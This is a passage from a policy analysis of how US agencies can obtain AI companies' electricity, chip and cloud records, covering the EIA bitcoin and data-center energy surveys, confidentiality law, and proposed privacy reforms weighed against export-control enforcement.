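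A federal survey of bitcoin mining, another power-hungry computing industry, failed in 2024 on procedural grounds. The Energy Information Administration (EIA), the Energy Department's statistical agency, wanted miners to report their electricity use every month. The Paperwork Reduction Act normally requires an agency to invite public comment before it puts the same questions to ten or more people or companies. EIA instead asked the White House budget office for emergency approval on January 24, arguing that a rising bitcoin price and a cold snap could together strain the power supply.

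The budget office agreed within two days. The survey covered 82 companies, according to *Texas Bitcoin miner sues feds over energy survey* (Rowe, 2024), and the first answers were due on February 23. Riot Platforms, a mining company, and the Texas Blockchain Council, a trade group, sued the day before the deadline.

A federal judge in Texas blocked the survey for 14 days, a ruling described in *Texas Blockchain Council, et al. v. Department of Energy, et al* by the plaintiffs' lawyers at NCLA. The judge held that the companies were likely to succeed under the Paperwork Reduction Act and the Administrative Procedure Act, and called EIA's 30-minute estimate for completing the form "extremely inaccurate, if not grossly misleading." Baker McKenzie's *To End a Lawsuit, Department of Energy Agrees to Halt Its Survey* (2024) explains that the order also required the government to sequester any answers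 it already had.

On March 1 EIA agreed to withdraw the survey, destroy the data and allow 60 days for public comment on any replacement. The settlement did not resolve whether the government could ask the same questions after following the proper procedure, and no court decided whether asking them was an unreasonable search.

The Paperwork Reduction Act gives some protection to companies with their own clusters, because an agency can't penalize them for ignoring a survey that lacks valid approval. But the Act delays surveys more than it limits them, and it doesn't apply when an agency investigates a specific company.

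### The data center energy survey

EIA has moved more slowly with data centers. In March 2026, it announced voluntary pilot studies in Texas, Washington state, and northern Virginia and Washington, DC, where it had identified 196 companies operating data centers (EIA 2026). The pilot topics included annual electricity use, on-site generation, cooling and servers. In an April letter to Senator Elizabeth Warren, EIA said it planned to develop a mandatory national survey after the pilots (EIA 2026).

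On November 27 the Energy Information Administration (EIA) proposed an annual survey, Form EIA-872, for data centers designed to supply at least one megawatt to their computing equipment. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) reports that EIA expects 1,400 responses a year, each taking about 8.7 hours. The public can comment until January 26, 2027. The notice doesn't specify whether answering will be mandatory, but the Federal Energy Administration Act of 1974 lets the government require information from major energy consumers.

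The threshold would cover facilities much smaller than the one in the earlier example, where each eight-chip server drew a peak of 8.4 kilowatts:

1,000 kilowatts ÷ 8.4 kilowatts per server = about 119 servers, or 950 chips

An annual total would reveal little about training, however. The example's servers would use roughly this much electricity during their 90-day run:

34 megawatts × 90 days × 24 hours = about 73,000 megawatt-hours

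A data center drawing a steady 8.4 megawatts all year would report the same amount. In a letter released by Senator Elizabeth Warren's office, senators asked EIA to also collect hourly and peak consumption. Hourly figures could show when a large job started and stopped, but not whether it was training.

EIA plans to collect the answers under the Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act of 2018. The Act protects companies better than most confidentiality rules do, because it limits how the government uses their information as well as who sees it. Officials may use answers collected under the Act's confidentiality pledge only for statistics, unless the company consents to another use. BIS therefore couldn't use a company's answers to investigate it or decide its license application. An official who willfully disclosed the answers without authority could face up to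 five years in prison.

Utilities may soon have to report on data centers too. 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, states that Congress passed a bill on December 1 requiring EIA to add computing sites to Form 861, its annual report for the electricity industry. It also states that federal energy regulators approved a register of customers using 50 megawatts or more. The example's 34 megawatts of servers would probably fall below that level even with cooling included. A company can't avoid these reports by keeping its logs private, because the utility supplies the information.

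*Information is Power* (2026), a paper from the AI policy advocacy group ARI, argues that Congress should make detailed electricity reporting mandatory. Grid operators who lack reliable figures have to plan conservatively, which can raise costs for other customers. Researchers have also lacked good data, and their estimates of the energy needed for one chatbot query range from 0.24 to 3 watt-hours. Addressing these problems doesn't require the government to identify who is training a model, so it is consistent with a statistics-only rule.

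### Models for reform

The table compares how one existing law and three proposals would affect the gaps for chipmakers, in-house clusters and private buyers.

| Model | Chipmaker volunteers records | Agency subpoenas in-house logs | Private buyer resells records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right to Financial Privacy Act | Would stop most disclosures, if Congress extended the model to chipmakers and corporate customers | Little change | Little change |
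| Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act | Might stop paid disclosures, but not free ones | No change | Would stop purchases by law enforcement and intelligence agencies |
| Pell and Salgado's SCA proposal | No clear change | No change | No clear change |
| Lu's limit on reporting | No change | Would narrow reporting rules, but not subpoenas | No change |

Congress passed the Right to Financial Privacy Act in 1978, two years after *Miller* left customers' bank records without Fourth Amendment protection. The Act generally prohibits banks from giving a customer's records to a federal agency unless the customer consents or the agency uses a subpoena, warrant or formal written request. An agency using an administrative subpoena must normally notify the customer, who has 10 days to object in court, or 14 if the notice comes by mail. The judge then considers whether the inquiry is legitimate and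 the records are relevant to it.

A law for computing similar to the 1978 Act would cover voluntary disclosure by chipmakers, which existing law does not, and would give cloud customers a hearing before a provider produced their records. It could also help civil regulators, because the 1978 Act lets agencies use its procedures to investigate civil violations, while a 2703(d) order is available only in criminal investigations.

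But Congress couldn't simply copy the Act's definitions. They cover individuals and partnerships of up to five people, not corporations, so even a typical AI company's bank records are unprotected. The Act also exempts grand jury subpoenas from its notice procedure and has special rules for intelligence agencies.

In April 2024, the House voted 219 to 199 to pass a version of the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act. The bill would have barred law enforcement and intelligence agencies from buying customer records that they would otherwise need legal process to obtain from a provider. It would also have stopped companies that store or process communications on a provider's behalf from voluntarily giving customers' records to the government. That restriction might have applied to some data center landlords.

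The Senate didn't pass the bill. In *What's at Stake in Chatrie v. United States*, Hendrix (2026) reports that one of Chatrie's lawyers urged Congress to act on the long-stalled bill without waiting for the Supreme Court. Even if the bill became law, a purely civil regulator could argue that it isn't a law enforcement agency and so may still buy the records.

Other reformers want to update the SCA itself. *The Privacy Law That's Supposed To Be Protecting Us Online Turns 40* (Dreeben and Patja, 2026) introduces a series of papers that the legal publication Lawfare commissioned on revising the SCA and related surveillance laws. In one of them, Pell and Salgado propose notice to users, a clearer role for providers in objecting to demands, and a single warrant requirement for contents. The warrant requirement would write *Warshak*'s protection for emails into the statute, but it wouldn't cover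 invoices or telemetry. Their definition of "processing services" could settle whether renting out bare-metal servers falls under the SCA. The definition would help protect records only if Congress kept the existing limits on disclosing them.

Lu recommends limiting reporting rules to objective measures of computing and transaction data, and limiting which companies have to report. For a company with its own cluster, this would keep a reporting rule from becoming a demand for code or weights. These limits would not restrict who may disclose the information the government asks for.

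Lu acknowledges that regulators would lose something, since a count of operations could help an agency decide which companies to question. But the count, though easy to measure, couldn't show which models were safe, because some harmful models need little computing.

### The case against notice and court orders

Stronger protection could make export controls harder to enforce. If BIS had to notify a suspected smuggler before obtaining chip locations from Nvidia, the smuggler could move the servers within a day. A developer who learned of an inquiry could copy its model weights abroad even faster. A 14-day objection period would also take up about 16% of a 90-day training run, and a judge would then need more time to decide.

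These risks justify delaying notice in some cases, but not abandoning it. The Right to Financial Privacy Act lets a judge postpone notice for up to 90 days, with extensions, if giving notice would probably lead to flight, destroyed evidence or similar harm. Speed matters less for past billing records because the provider holds them, the customer can't alter them, and under the SCA an agency can require the provider to preserve them while a court considers an objection.

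Restricting voluntary disclosure could also stop a chipmaker from reporting that a chip has disappeared, even though it may be the first to notice. The 1978 Act allows a bank to tell the government whom it suspects and of what kind of violation, but not to hand over the full account records. A chipmaker could have a similar right to report that a chip had failed its location check. BIS would then use legal process to get the rest of the customer's readings.

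The objection to court orders is more serious for safety oversight, because an agency must present facts about a particular company to get an order, and it may have none about a training run that nobody has reported. Requiring an order for every record could leave regulators unaware of the runs they most need to examine. A short compulsory notice of the kind Lu considers lawful would address that problem, and the law could still require an order for telemetry and a warrant for contents.
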